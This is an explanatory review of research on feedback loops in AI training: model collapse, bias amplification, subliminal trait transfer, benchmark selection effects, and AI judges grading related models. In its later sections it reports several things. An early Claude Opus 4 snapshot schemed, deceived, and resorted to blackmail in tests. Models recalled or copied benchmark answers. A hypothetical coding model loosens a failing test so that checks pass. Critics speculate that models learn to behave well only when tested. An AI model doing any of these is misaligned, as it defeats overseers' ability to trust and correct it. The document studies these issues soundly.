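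Even a mild collapse may harm some communities more than others. *Position* (2026) concedes that nobody yet knows how common or severe the problem is, but argues that it will most affect communities with little digital text. This is consistent with the fact that rare examples are the most likely to disappear when models train on earlier models' outputs. The paper recommends that governments and universities set aside datasets that represent their cultures and are certain to contain only real data.

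### When the old model supplies the answer key

In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) studied how a replacing loop affects different groups of people. They trained chains of image classifiers, each learning from its predecessor's labels. Two of the four datasets contained faces. The other two contained handwritten or photographed digits, which the researchers coloured to create a majority and a minority group. They treated one class of digits as the favourable result, like an approved loan.

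Over 40 generations, accuracy on the digits fell by 10 to 15%. On the photographed digits, the difference between the groups' chances of a favourable label grew by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. On FairFace, a collection of faces balanced by race and gender, accuracy at predicting gender started at 57%, only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing, and fell to that level within ten generations.

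The researchers then tested the same classifiers against labels from the preceding classifier instead of the original labels. By this measure, each classifier was nearly 100% accurate and its error rates did not differ between groups. A developer whose test labels come from the same source as the training labels would get these reassuring results, and could detect the decline only by testing against original labels stored before the loop began.

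In further experiments, the pictures also came from a chain of image generators, each trained on the previous one's pictures. The handwritten digits blurred into a shape like an 8, which is roughly what all ten digits look like when superimposed. The 8 happened to belong to the favourable class, so that class came to dominate. Among the celebrity faces, the minority group disappeared completely. On FairFace, the pictures deteriorated badly, but the proportions of the groups stayed stable. Wyllie and colleagues conclude that it is difficult to predict which group or class will dominate.

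The decline was much slower when half the training data stayed real. But the simulation assumed that people leave a system that serves them badly, so the real half became skewed as well.

Wyllie and colleagues tried to correct for bias in the loop by selecting training batches with equal numbers from each combination of group and label, as far as the available pictures allowed. In the classifier chains, this reduced unfairness on both sets of digits and on the celebrity faces. It did not help on FairFace, because the generator produced too few faces from the smaller groups. They call their set-up a worst case because all the synthetic data came from the immediately preceding models, whereas on the web it would come from many models of different ages.

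### Does fairness fail first?

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) reports experiments in which gender bias grew before the usual signs of model collapse appeared. If this order holds, losses in overall quality would come too late to warn of the damage to particular groups.

The experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, and 27,752 short biographies of real people in 28 professions. The model first trained on these biographies (round 0). It then generated a synthetic set of the same size, trained on that, and repeated the process for five rounds. In the *recursive* regime, each round continued from the previous round's weights. In the *iterative* regime, only the text passed from one round to the next, and training restarted from the same earlier model each time.

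The researchers also compared two ways of writing the biographies. In the *seeded* version, the model received the first 30 tokens of a real biography and continued it, so nearly half of the average text was still human-written. In the *few-shot* version, the model received three real biographies as examples and wrote a new one.

To measure bias, they showed the model real biographies and had it choose between the person's true profession and a similar one, such as nurse or physician. For each profession, they took the difference between the model's accuracy for men and for women, then combined the 28 differences into a single gap. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects on which guessing scores about 25%. The table compares the recursive regime with a control model that kept training on the human biographies.

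| Round | Seeded: gap | Seeded: MMLU | Few-shot: gap | Few-shot: MMLU | Human text only: gap | Human text only: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0 | 16.4 | 40.6 | 12.6 | 40.3 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5 | 18.8 | 38.8 | 11.3 | 38.2 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5 | 15.6 | 29.2 | 12.4 | 36.3 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8 | 13.9 | 26.9 | 12.6 | 34.6 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1 | 13.5 | 24.6 | – | – |

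By the last seeded round, the model recognised male nurses 43 percentage points less often than female ones, up from 9 points at the start. It recognised female attorneys 49 points less often than male ones, up from about 20. The alternative answer was physician for nurses and paralegal for attorneys, so the model's mistakes followed gender stereotypes.

Proskurina and colleagues emphasise that perplexity meanwhile improved, from 16.1 to 10.6 in the seeded run. But they measured it on each round's own training data, so the drop means that the model predicted its predecessor's writing more easily, as one would expect if that writing were becoming more uniform. Shumailov and colleagues had tested their models on real text, where perplexity got worse. The improvement is therefore weak evidence of whether collapse had begun.

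MMLU scores partly support the claim. In the first seeded round they barely changed, while the gap widened by 2.7 points. After that they fell steadily and were ten points lower by round 5, so general ability did not stay stable as the bias grew. In the few-shot run, the gap widened until round 2 and then shrank almost to its starting value, while MMLU scores fell to chance level. The gap may have shrunk because the model had degraded. A model that can no longer tell two professions apart will make similar mistakes about men and women, and accuracy on the profession test had fallen from 80% to 72%.

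The results are also noisy, and the paper reports no repeat runs or error bars. In the iterative regime with seeded text, the gap over the five rounds was 17.5, 17.4, 14.2, 18.3 and 17.9. The disadvantage of male nurses in the same run was 27, 15, 8, 49 and 12 points. When figures jump by several points between rounds for no apparent reason, a rise of 2.7 in a single round cannot establish which measure moved first.

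The other bias tests gave conflicting results. In the seeded recursive run, the score on one set of gender stereotypes, SoFA, doubled from 0.51 to 1.02. On another set, CrowS-Pairs, the share of pairs in which the model favoured the stereotyped sentence fell from 57.8% to 55.6% after five rounds.

The paper's best evidence is its comparison with a control trained on human text. The control's gap never rose above its starting value of 13.2, whereas the gap with synthetic text was above 13.2 in all 20 measurements (five rounds in each of four set-ups). Synthetic biographies therefore seem to have made this model more biased, although measurements from successive rounds of one chain are not independent. MMLU fell almost as far with human text (to 34.6 in round 4) as with seeded synthetic text (33.8). Most of that loss apparently came from training repeatedly on only short biographies, so MMLU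 was a poor gauge of collapse in the seeded run. The experiment therefore supports a link between synthetic text and bias better than the claim about which fails first.

### Traits that fade, and a kind of training that makes them grow

The broadest experiment so far found much less amplification. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave language models one of seven traits, including flattery, contempt for humanity, superstitious optimism and a mystical, blissful tone. They then trained each model on its predecessor's outputs. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further.) OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a run as amplification if, in the fourth round or later, the score rose at least 15 points above that of the first model with the trait.

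When each successor restarted from the original model and learned by imitating its predecessor's text, the traits mostly held steady or faded. Only 12 of 270 runs with free-form documents showed amplification, and those exceptions were sensitive to small changes in the setup. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model trained on 24 examples of it, but almost disappeared by the sixth round when the first model trained on 26. Amplification also tended to ruin the text. The model with the highest score for optimism wrote little except lucky emoji, which any user would notice.

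A trait can do harm even if it stays constant. With enough data, the mystical tone lasted for at least 20 rounds without growing or fading.

Roe and colleagues got a different result with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour one over the other. In each pair, they marked the latest model's answer as better than the original model's, and each round started from the previous round's weights. Optimism and bliss grew from round to round in most runs, sometimes to the maximum, and the text usually stayed coherent. When every round restarted from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared.

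A likely reason is that imitation trains a successor to match its predecessor, while preference training rewards whatever distinguishes the predecessor from the original model, so the successor can go further than its predecessor. Companies that keep updating a model from users' choices are doing something closer to preference training. However, the experiment assumes that users always prefer the newer style, and Roe and colleagues accept that real users may stop preferring it once a trait becomes extreme.

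The results for the biographies only partly support the idea that continuing from old weights makes things worse. With seeded text, the gap peaked at 20.4 when training continued and at 18.3 when it restarted. With few-shot text, the peak was higher when training restarted (19.7) than when it continued (18.8).

Political bias may behave differently from these traits. Roe and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues, first released in 2024, in which GPT-2's political bias grew over repeated training cycles. In *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (2025), Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues put that growth at 15 to 30% over several generations, but do not say on what scale. Roe's group tested newer and larger models, and political bias was not among its seven traits, so both results can be right.

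Kattamuri and colleagues' own experiment examines gender bias in Google's Gemma-2-2b-it. It covers only half of the loop, because they never retrained the model. They gave it 50 instructions, such as "Describe the responsibilities of a nurse", had it write five new ones from each, and fed those back in until they had 6,250 after three rounds. Developers produce synthetic training data in a similar way, so the experiment shows what can happen to a bias before any training.

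The researchers started from three sets of instructions with low, medium and high levels of stereotyping. One measure used embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, to find instructions that leaned strongly towards one gender. By this measure, bias rose from 0.080 to 0.109 in the low set, but fell from 0.180 to 0.134 in the medium set and from 0.273 to 0.203 in the high set. The researchers conclude that the model moves any starting material towards its own level of bias, which they put between 0.11 and 0.13.

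A pull towards a common level is plausible, but the level is uncertain. On the first measure, the third set was still at 0.203 when the experiment ended. A second measure, which counted stereotyped pairings of pronouns and jobs, rose from 0.200 to 0.342 in the low set and from 0.467 to 0.579 in the medium set, and stayed near 0.54 in the high set. These scores also seem to move towards a common level, but a high one. A developer who relied on the first measure would have recorded an improvement in the medium set, even though the second measure showed more stereotypes there.

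The group also compared remedies. Adding a gender-swapped partner for each instruction, such as one about a male nurse, cut average bias from 0.207 to 0.018 in a simple classifier trained on the results. Deleting the most stereotyped instructions reduced the classifier's bias for the low set but doubled it for the medium set.

### A preference that survives in numbers

A trait can pass from one model to another through data that show no sign of it, so deleting biased outputs before training may not prevent bias from spreading. Cloud and colleagues call this *subliminal learning* in a 2026 *Nature* paper. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a liking for a particular animal, and had it write something unrelated, mainly sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on the filtered sequences acquired the trait.

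In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, a student trained on numbers written by a teacher picked up the teacher's trait only if the two had the same base model or already behaved very similarly. The training that gives the teacher its trait changes many of its weights slightly, and those changes also affect which numbers it writes. A student with the same starting weights can learn to copy the numbers by making similar changes, and so picks up some of the trait. Cloud and colleagues prove that if the two models start from the same weights, a small enough training step toward imitating the teacher, on any data, cannot move the student away from the teacher. Successive versions from one company can easily meet this condition, because a developer may train several from the same base.

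Cloud's group tested a single step from teacher to student. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, extended the chain to ten steps. They trained only the first model, a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on text about owls, using 90 examples that expressed a preference for them. This teacher then generated 30,000 continuations of random number sequences, and a filter discarded every output that contained anything except digits, spaces and punctuation. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining outputs, then used the number sequences it generated to train the next copy.

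The researchers tested each generation on 20 questions that asked it to choose an animal, and collected three answers to each. Across three separate chains, the teachers mentioned owls in every answer. The first generation of students did so in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1% (38 of 180). The untreated base model never mentioned them in 300 answers.

Vo and colleagues also measured how far each student's internal activity had shifted from the base model's in the same direction as the teachers'. The first students had shifted 71 to 80% as far as their teachers, depending on the layer of the network. In two of the three layers they examined most closely, the tenth generation was still at about 58%. The decline closely followed a power law: the remaining shift fell by about 7% each time the number of generations doubled. If that continued, 45% would be left after 100 generations. Ten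 generations are too few to tell whether the shift would eventually reach zero.

An ordinary test could easily miss the preference, because a changed system prompt stopped the students from showing it even though they still had it. All the students had trained with Qwen's default system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a user's message. When the researchers left it blank, the tenth generation mentioned owls in none of 180 answers, although the internal signal was still positive for every question. The researchers then calculated the difference between a tenth-generation student's activity and the base model's, and added it to the base model's activity, again with a blank system prompt. At the strongest setting, the base model mentioned owls in 19% of its answers.

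These chains are favourable cases, because Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers for the unusually large share of their outputs that passed the filter. Among eight teachers that differed only in their random seeds, that share ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. In a fourth chain, the teacher answered mostly in words, so the filter left little to train on and the trait died out. The experiment also covered only one harmless preference in one model, and trained only a small set of added weights. Vo and colleagues cite work by Nief and colleagues in which subliminal learning disappeared when training changed all the weights. They also cite a study by Aden-Ali and colleagues in which ordinary language, unlike numbers, carried a trait between models of different designs.

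Every student in the ten-generation chains started from a fresh copy of the base model. Nobody has yet tested whether a hidden preference would grow under the continual preference training that strengthened optimism and bliss, or whether a model that no longer mentions owls can still pass the preference on.

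## Choosing versions by benchmark score

In the laboratory chains, each model usually had one successor. A company is more likely to train several candidates for its next version, test them all and release the one with the best score. This selection causes *inflation*, meaning that the winner's score overstates how good the winner is. It also causes *drift*, meaning that the winner tends to have more of any trait that raises the score, including harmful ones, and the trait can grow from version to version.

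### A lucky score and a changed model

A benchmark score is an average over a limited number of tasks, so it always includes some luck. If a model can solve 80% of all tasks of some kind, its score on 500 of them will typically differ from 80% by about 1.8 percentage points. Statisticians call this typical difference the standard error.

Suppose a developer tests 27 variants on 500 tasks, each variant has a true success rate of 80%, and their chance errors are independent. The highest of 27 draws from a bell curve is, on average, about two standard errors above the mean, so the top variant would score about 83.6%. On 500 new tasks, it would score around 80%.

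Variants of one model tend to pass and fail the same tasks, so their scores differ less by chance, and picking the highest score inflates it less. If the correlation between their scores is ρ, the inflation is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be for independent scores. For the best of 27 variants, the inflation is 1.4 standard errors at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.6 at a correlation of 0.9.

Drift needs a different calculation. As a hypothetical example, suppose a harmful trait has a correlation of 0.3 with the benchmark score, and the developer releases the highest-scoring of ten candidates. The top scorer is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean score. Its expected level of the trait is 0.3 × 1.54 = 0.46 standard deviations above the candidates' average. Because the correlation is weak, the winner will still have less of the trait than the average candidate in about one release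 in three.

The coding model writes some web forms that blind people cannot use because it leaves out the screen-reader labels. If the candidates do this in 10% of forms on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the winner will do it in about 10.9%. Ten full shifts of that size would raise the figure to 19%.

The shifts add up only if the next candidates inherit them. Candidates start at the winner's level if the developer continues training from the winner's weights, and perhaps if it trains them on the winner's outputs. If they keep only half of the accumulated shift each time, the total levels off at 0.92 standard deviations. If they start from the same base model and human data each time, nothing accumulates. For the shifts to keep adding up, the new candidates must also continue to differ in the trait, the trait must continue to raise the score, and no other test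 or complaint can push the other way. A harmful trait that lowers the score will become rarer for the same reason.

Fresh test questions remove inflation, but they don't reduce drift if they reward the same trait. A more precise benchmark can even speed up drift. If half the variation in the candidates' scores is luck, removing all the luck would raise the correlation in the example from 0.3 to 0.42, and the shift per round from 0.46 to 0.65 standard deviations.

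### How much of a lead is luck

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much the winner's score is inflated on public leaderboards. One was SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix 500 real problems reported in public software projects. They repeatedly drew smaller random samples of these problems and ranked all 173 models on each sample. They then measured how far the winner's score in the sample exceeded its score on the full benchmark, and adjusted for the sample size.

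The two models tied for first place scored 79.2%, and the estimated inflation was 0.9 points, which is larger than seven of the top score's 13 rises in 2025. Eleven other models scored too close to the two leaders to be distinguished from them. Across 14 benchmarks, the inflation of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

To check the correction, Xu and colleagues ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The leaders' scores were off by an average of 2.38 points without the correction and 0.73 with it. The inflation shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks.

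These estimates cover only the models on the leaderboard. If a company tested other variants and didn't publish their scores, the inflation may be larger.

### Twenty-seven private variants

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a rating for each language model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combines records of 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

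"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 study of Chatbot Arena, found that providers could test several unreleased variants in private and publish only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 private variants for the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena.

Singh and colleagues could not see how Meta's variants had scored, so they ran their own small test. They submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy was rated 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. They also submitted two different variants of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059.

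LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlap, so the difference between their scores is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a provider exploits this noise when it publishes the best of many scores. The test shows that the opportunity exists, though one pair of copies is not enough to measure how large it is.

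The main disagreement is over the size of the gain. The paper by Singh's group reports simulated gains of about 100 rating points for ten variants in one place and about 50 for twenty in another. LMArena objects that the simulation assumes an arbitrary spread between variants. By LMArena's own analysis, testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each adds about 11 points. LMArena also says the gain fades as new votes come in. It should, because once the lucky votes make up only half of the total, they inflate the score half as much. Under a policy LMArena published in May 2025, if a provider tested more than ten variants in parallel, the released model's score stays "provisional" until the model has 2,000 fresh votes.

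Fresh votes cannot undo a real change in the model, however. LMArena said that the Llama 4 variant on its leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Such a model would keep winning votes from new visitors. LMArena does not object to optimising for votes in general, and argues in a statement quoted by The Decoder that if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". This is true to the extent that people vote for what is good for them and for others.

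The Arena can also shape models through training data, because providers receive many of the requests that visitors type. Singh's group estimates that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 open-weight models together received 30%. Of the requests from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025.

The researchers tested how much such data help by training three copies of one model on different mixtures. They ran each copy on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena requests, and an AI judge compared its answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B. They also used MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, to check general ability.

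| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while the exam score fell slightly. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has no human voters, so the experiment is not evidence about the Arena. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena rankings. But a correlation found across existing models may not hold once a developer trains for the test, so LMArena's objection to the 112% figure is reasonable. Still, the experiment shows that a developer can more than double a score of this kind without any gain on a general exam.

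### Which leads survive hidden selection

Outsiders rarely know how many variants a company tried. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) therefore calculates how many hidden variants there could be for a published lead to still hold up.

The researchers examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different providers on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages the results of six benchmarks. In 391 of the pairs, the higher-ranked model's lead was too small to rule out chance, even if its provider had tested no other versions. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors.

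The model in first place led by 2.61 standard errors, which would normally be convincing. In the simplest calculation, that lead stays convincing with at most 13 to 17 hidden variants, depending on how similar the variants are. A stricter calculation, which allows for selection also distorting other estimates, lowers that limit to eight under one of these similarity assumptions. With 27 variants, the number Meta tested on the Arena, the lead would stay convincing only if every pair of variants had a correlation of at least 0.85. On a later edition of the same leaderboard, the fourth-placed model led by 3.01 standard errors, and at the assumed correlation of 0.56 its lead stayed convincing with 27 variants in every version of the calculation.

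The similarity between versions is hard to measure even with full access. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small model and compared their answers on two tests. Question by question, the correlation was about 0.9, but it was only 0.46 for the average of the two test scores, which a leaderboard would rank. The average gives both tests equal weight, though one has 1,319 questions and the other 14,042. Nearly all the chance variation in the average comes from the shorter test, on which the variants differed more. When the researchers treated whole subjects in the longer test as the sampling unit, instead of single questions, the correlation for the average rose to 0.92. For the best of 27 versions, a correlation of 0.46 implies that the score is inflated by about 1.5 standard errors, while 0.92 implies about 0.6.

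A lead that fails this check may still be real, since the check only tests whether chance could explain it. The calculation also assumes that the provider fixed its list of candidates before seeing any scores. Yang and Chen exclude cases where a company uses benchmark results to design its next candidates, which is normal when one version follows another.

### Old test sets lasted better than expected

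The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that if people keep choosing the model with the fewest errors on a test set, its error rate on that set will understate its true error rate, "sometimes substantially". *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) explains that designing models one after another makes this worse, because someone who has seen how earlier models scored can build the next one to fit the quirks of that test.

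Thousands of papers had used the image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in this way, so Recht and colleagues built new test sets for both in 2018 and 2019, following the original methods. Accuracy dropped by 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14% on ImageNet. But the models ranked in nearly the same order as before, and the researchers attributed most of the drop to small differences between the old and new pictures. Roelofs and colleagues examined about a hundred contests on Kaggle, where teams compete to build the best model and the organisers keep some test data secret, and found little sign of overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) calls these results deeply surprising.

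Test set size is part of the explanation. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* notes that test sets in machine learning typically have at least 10,000 examples. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is then 0.4 points, so the best of 27 independent variants would gain only 0.8 points by chance. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, it could gain 3.6 points.

In more recent experiments, too, the effect was usually mild. For *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks. For each model design, they tried 30 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and chose the best one either on separate data or on the test set itself. Choosing on the test set inflated the scores, but often by less than other sources of noise, and the designs kept almost the same ranking. Overtuning means ending up with worse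 settings because they look better on the data used for choosing. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found none in about 60% of the searches it analysed.

The ranking held in Fregonara's experiment because every design received the same treatment. Treatment is unequal if one company tests 27 variants and another tests one. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that scores are consistently biased upward when developers tune a language model's set-up on a benchmark and report the score of the winning set-up. Fregonara and colleagues also cite work by Koleiev and colleagues in which a single model tuned on the test data reached the top ranks of a leaderboard.

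These findings are reassuring about inflation, but they are much weaker evidence about drift, because a new test set built like the old one will reward the same traits. If ImageNet's photos favoured models that guess from stereotypes, a faithful copy would favour them too, and the unchanged ranking would be falsely reassuring.

### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

Another advantage of the old image benchmarks over today's tests was that models trained on a fixed set of pictures that did not include the answers. Language models train on much of the public internet, where the solutions to public tests often appear.

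SWE-bench Verified came out in August 2024, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tasks and leaked answers as the reasons.

Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. Some tests required a specific function name that was not in the task description, and others checked for features nobody had asked for. If all 82 tasks were impossible to solve honestly, the highest score possible without cheating would be 83.6%, and the best model had already reached 80.9%.

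A model could still pass some of the flawed tasks if it remembered the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled a setting that the tests required but the task did not mention. The setting appears in the software's later release notes. OpenAI also questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Choosing the highest scorer among the top models could therefore mean choosing the one that best remembered the answers.

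OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and the best models' scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. For 9.4% of the tasks, reviewers most often objected that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

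Models can also find the answers during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from a project's stored history of changes. Before running SWE-bench Verified, the research group Epoch AI deletes the later history and cuts off internet access.

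Choosing versions by benchmark score could make habits such as copying answers and stopping at a partial fix more common, because they raise the score even though they make the product worse. OpenAI's audit does not track these habits across versions, so it cannot show whether this has happened.

Nearly all the findings so far concern capability. If a coding score is a point too high, a customer may choose the wrong product, but the error does not by itself hurt anyone. The image replications measured accuracy, not who was harmed by the models' mistakes. Arena votes are more relevant to harm, since a model can win them by flattering people, but Singh and colleagues did not measure flattery. Selection affects harm most directly when the benchmarks are safety tests.

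### Training until the safety tests pass

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes the safety tests the company ran before releasing the models. Anthropic tested many snapshots, which are copies of a model saved during training, and used the results to guide further training. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested an early snapshot of Opus 4 and advised against releasing it because it schemed and deceived so often. Apollo did not test the version that Anthropic released.

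Critics object that if a developer keeps training a model until it passes the tests and then releases it, the released model is certain to have passed, whatever the reason. The training may have removed the bad behaviour, taught the model to behave well only in the tested situations, or taught it to recognise tests and behave well only during them. The test results look the same in all three cases, so they are weak evidence of how the model will behave in situations that nobody tested.

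Choosing among snapshots can give an unsafe model a clean test result, even without any retraining. Suppose every snapshot misbehaves in 5% of situations, and the developer tests each one in 50 situations. A single snapshot has an 8% chance of passing every test. If the developer tests 27 snapshots whose failures are independent, the chance that at least one passes every test is 88%. A clean result from one randomly chosen snapshot is 13 times likelier if the model is safe than if it misbehaves at this rate. A clean result from the best of 27 is only 1.1 times likelier, so it is almost no evidence of safety. The chosen snapshot still misbehaves in 5% of situations, and 50 new tests would probably expose it.

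*Notes on Claude 4 system card* applies similar reasoning to audits. If auditors find only the easy problems, fixing those does not mean the system has passed an audit, because the hard problems may remain. The paper argues that the auditors should have repeated their work on the final version.

Members of the Anthropic team have answered parts of the criticism. They say that in most of the assessment, people and automated tools searched for requests that would make the model misbehave, adapting as they went, rather than using a fixed list of questions. This makes it harder for a model to pass by learning particular cases. They concede that the same problem can recur with these searches, since a developer could keep training until its best search methods stop finding anything.

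The team also says it did not train against every problem it found. In some tests, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail. Anthropic tried only in general ways to improve the model's character and did not train it on similar scenarios, because it did not understand the cause and thought such a patch would be too narrow. The blackmail tests therefore kept more of their value as evidence. When one test's results had strongly influenced training, the team gave more weight to other tests, although it had not set any aside for the end.

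Examining snapshots from throughout training also gives a team more chances to notice a model learning to deceive its testers, since such a model would probably make mistakes at some stage. This is a good argument against the possibility that a model is secretly scheming, but a weaker one against the possibility that it has simply learned which situations to be careful in, because then it has no deception to reveal.

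The team's most basic answer is that the assessment was never meant to prove the model safe. It says the case for release rested mainly on the model's limited ability to cause a catastrophe, even if it tried. In saying so, the team accepts much of the criticism, and its argument weakens as models become more capable.

One remedy is to withhold some safety tests from the people who train the model and run them only on the final candidate. If the candidate fails, though, the developer will try to repair it and test it again, and the results of the reserved tests then start to influence training too. These tests lose their value more slowly than tests run on every snapshot, but a developer that wants to keep relying on them has to keep writing new ones.

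## Models that grade, filter and test other models

Developers increasingly use a language model to run safety tests and read the results, even when they withhold those tests from the people who train the model being tested. The grader is often an earlier version or a close relative of that model. This saves money, since no company could pay people to read every transcript that a modern training run produces. But the grader may share the errors of the model it checks, and the developer can then mistake their agreement for evidence that both are right.

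### One error, five jobs

Models now help build other models in at least five ways. They write example answers for training, as OpenAI mentioned in its account of GPT-4o. They filter training data. They supply rewards. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, partly by reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts replace human ratings. As *AI judges*, they grade other models' outputs. They also write and repair the code that runs the tests.

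The coding model's web forms show how one error could get through all five. Suppose the current version leaves out the screen-reader labels in a tenth of its forms, and the company uses it to write examples for its successor. About a tenth of the examples then lack labels. Another copy of the model filters the examples for quality, but it rejects only forms that crash or lose data, so the unlabelled ones stay. During reinforcement learning, a judge from the same family compares pairs of forms and slightly prefers the shorter one. The same judge later grades the finished version and rates its forms as clean and correct.

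One old test still fails any form without labels. Shortly before the release, an engineer asks the model to fix whatever is failing. The model treats the test as outdated and loosens it, so every check passes.

Five checks are much safer than one if their mistakes are independent. If each check misses a random fifth of all faults, all five miss about one fault in 3,000 (0.2⁵). But if half of each check's misses come from a blind spot shared by the whole model family, the same 10% of faults escape every check. All five then miss slightly more than 10% of faults, over 300 times as many. Each check still misses a fifth of faults, so a developer who measured them one at a time would not notice the difference. A sixth check from the same family would catch almost no additional faults.

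Models can miss a fault because of their instructions rather than their weights. Most current models could probably spot a missing label if asked to look for it, but none of the instructions mentions blind users, so the fault gets through. A judge from another company might miss it too if it received the same instructions. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that an evaluation works only if its tasks and scoring code capture the evaluator's intent and resist gaming, but a model that repairs scoring code has to guess that intent.

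At least one quirk, a fairly harmless one, has spread among real models through a feedback loop. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, cites an OpenAI account of a loop that made several models fixate on creatures such as goblins.

### A judge that favours its own students

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) directly measured one kind of shared error in *Preference Leakage*. They studied cases where one model writes the training data for a "student" model and a related model then judges the student. Preference leakage occurs when the judge overrates the student because the student has picked up habits of style, format or wording that the judge tends to score highly.

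The data-writing model and the judge can be related in three ways. They can be the same model. One can be fine-tuned from the other's weights or trained on the other's outputs. Or they can belong to the same family, like two sizes or versions of GPT, and so share much of their design and training data.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 requests. The researchers then trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. They used versions of the smaller models that had not been trained to follow instructions, because that training might have contained another model's text. The three large models then judged the trained copies against each other, two at a time, on two sets of questions.

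To measure the favour, take one student and compare the share of contests it wins under its own teacher, *w*, with the share it wins under the rival's teacher, *v*. The favour is the amount by which *w* exceeds the average of the two, as a fraction of that average:

(*w* − *a*)/*a*, where *a* = (*w* + *v*)/2.

The preference leakage score is the mean of this figure for the two students. Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 62% of contests when GPT-4o judges and 38% when Gemini does. Its average is 50%, and 62% is 12 points above that, so the favour is 12/50, or 24%. If there are no ties, Gemini's student wins 62% when Gemini judges and 38% when GPT-4o does. Its figure is therefore also 24%, as is the score for the pair.

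That is close to the actual result for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the pair the researchers used to compare the relations. The last column gives each score as a win rate, assuming the students are evenly matched.

| Relation between data-writing model and judge | Leakage score | Contests a student wins under the related judge |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% | 62% |
| Inheritance, different training requests | 22.3% | 61% |
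| Inheritance, same training requests | 19.3% | 60% |
| Same family, close versions | 8.9% | 54% |
| Same family, more distant versions | 2.8% | 51% |

Inheritance matters most for successive versions, because a developer may train a new version on its predecessor's answers and then use the predecessor, or a model derived from it, as the judge. In Li and colleagues' experiment, inheritance produced almost as much bias in the judge as using the same model to write the training answers and to judge. A developer who picks the candidate that the judge scores highest will tend to choose one that resembles the old version over one that people would have preferred. They tested only one step from teacher to student, so their results don't show how the bias would grow over several releases.

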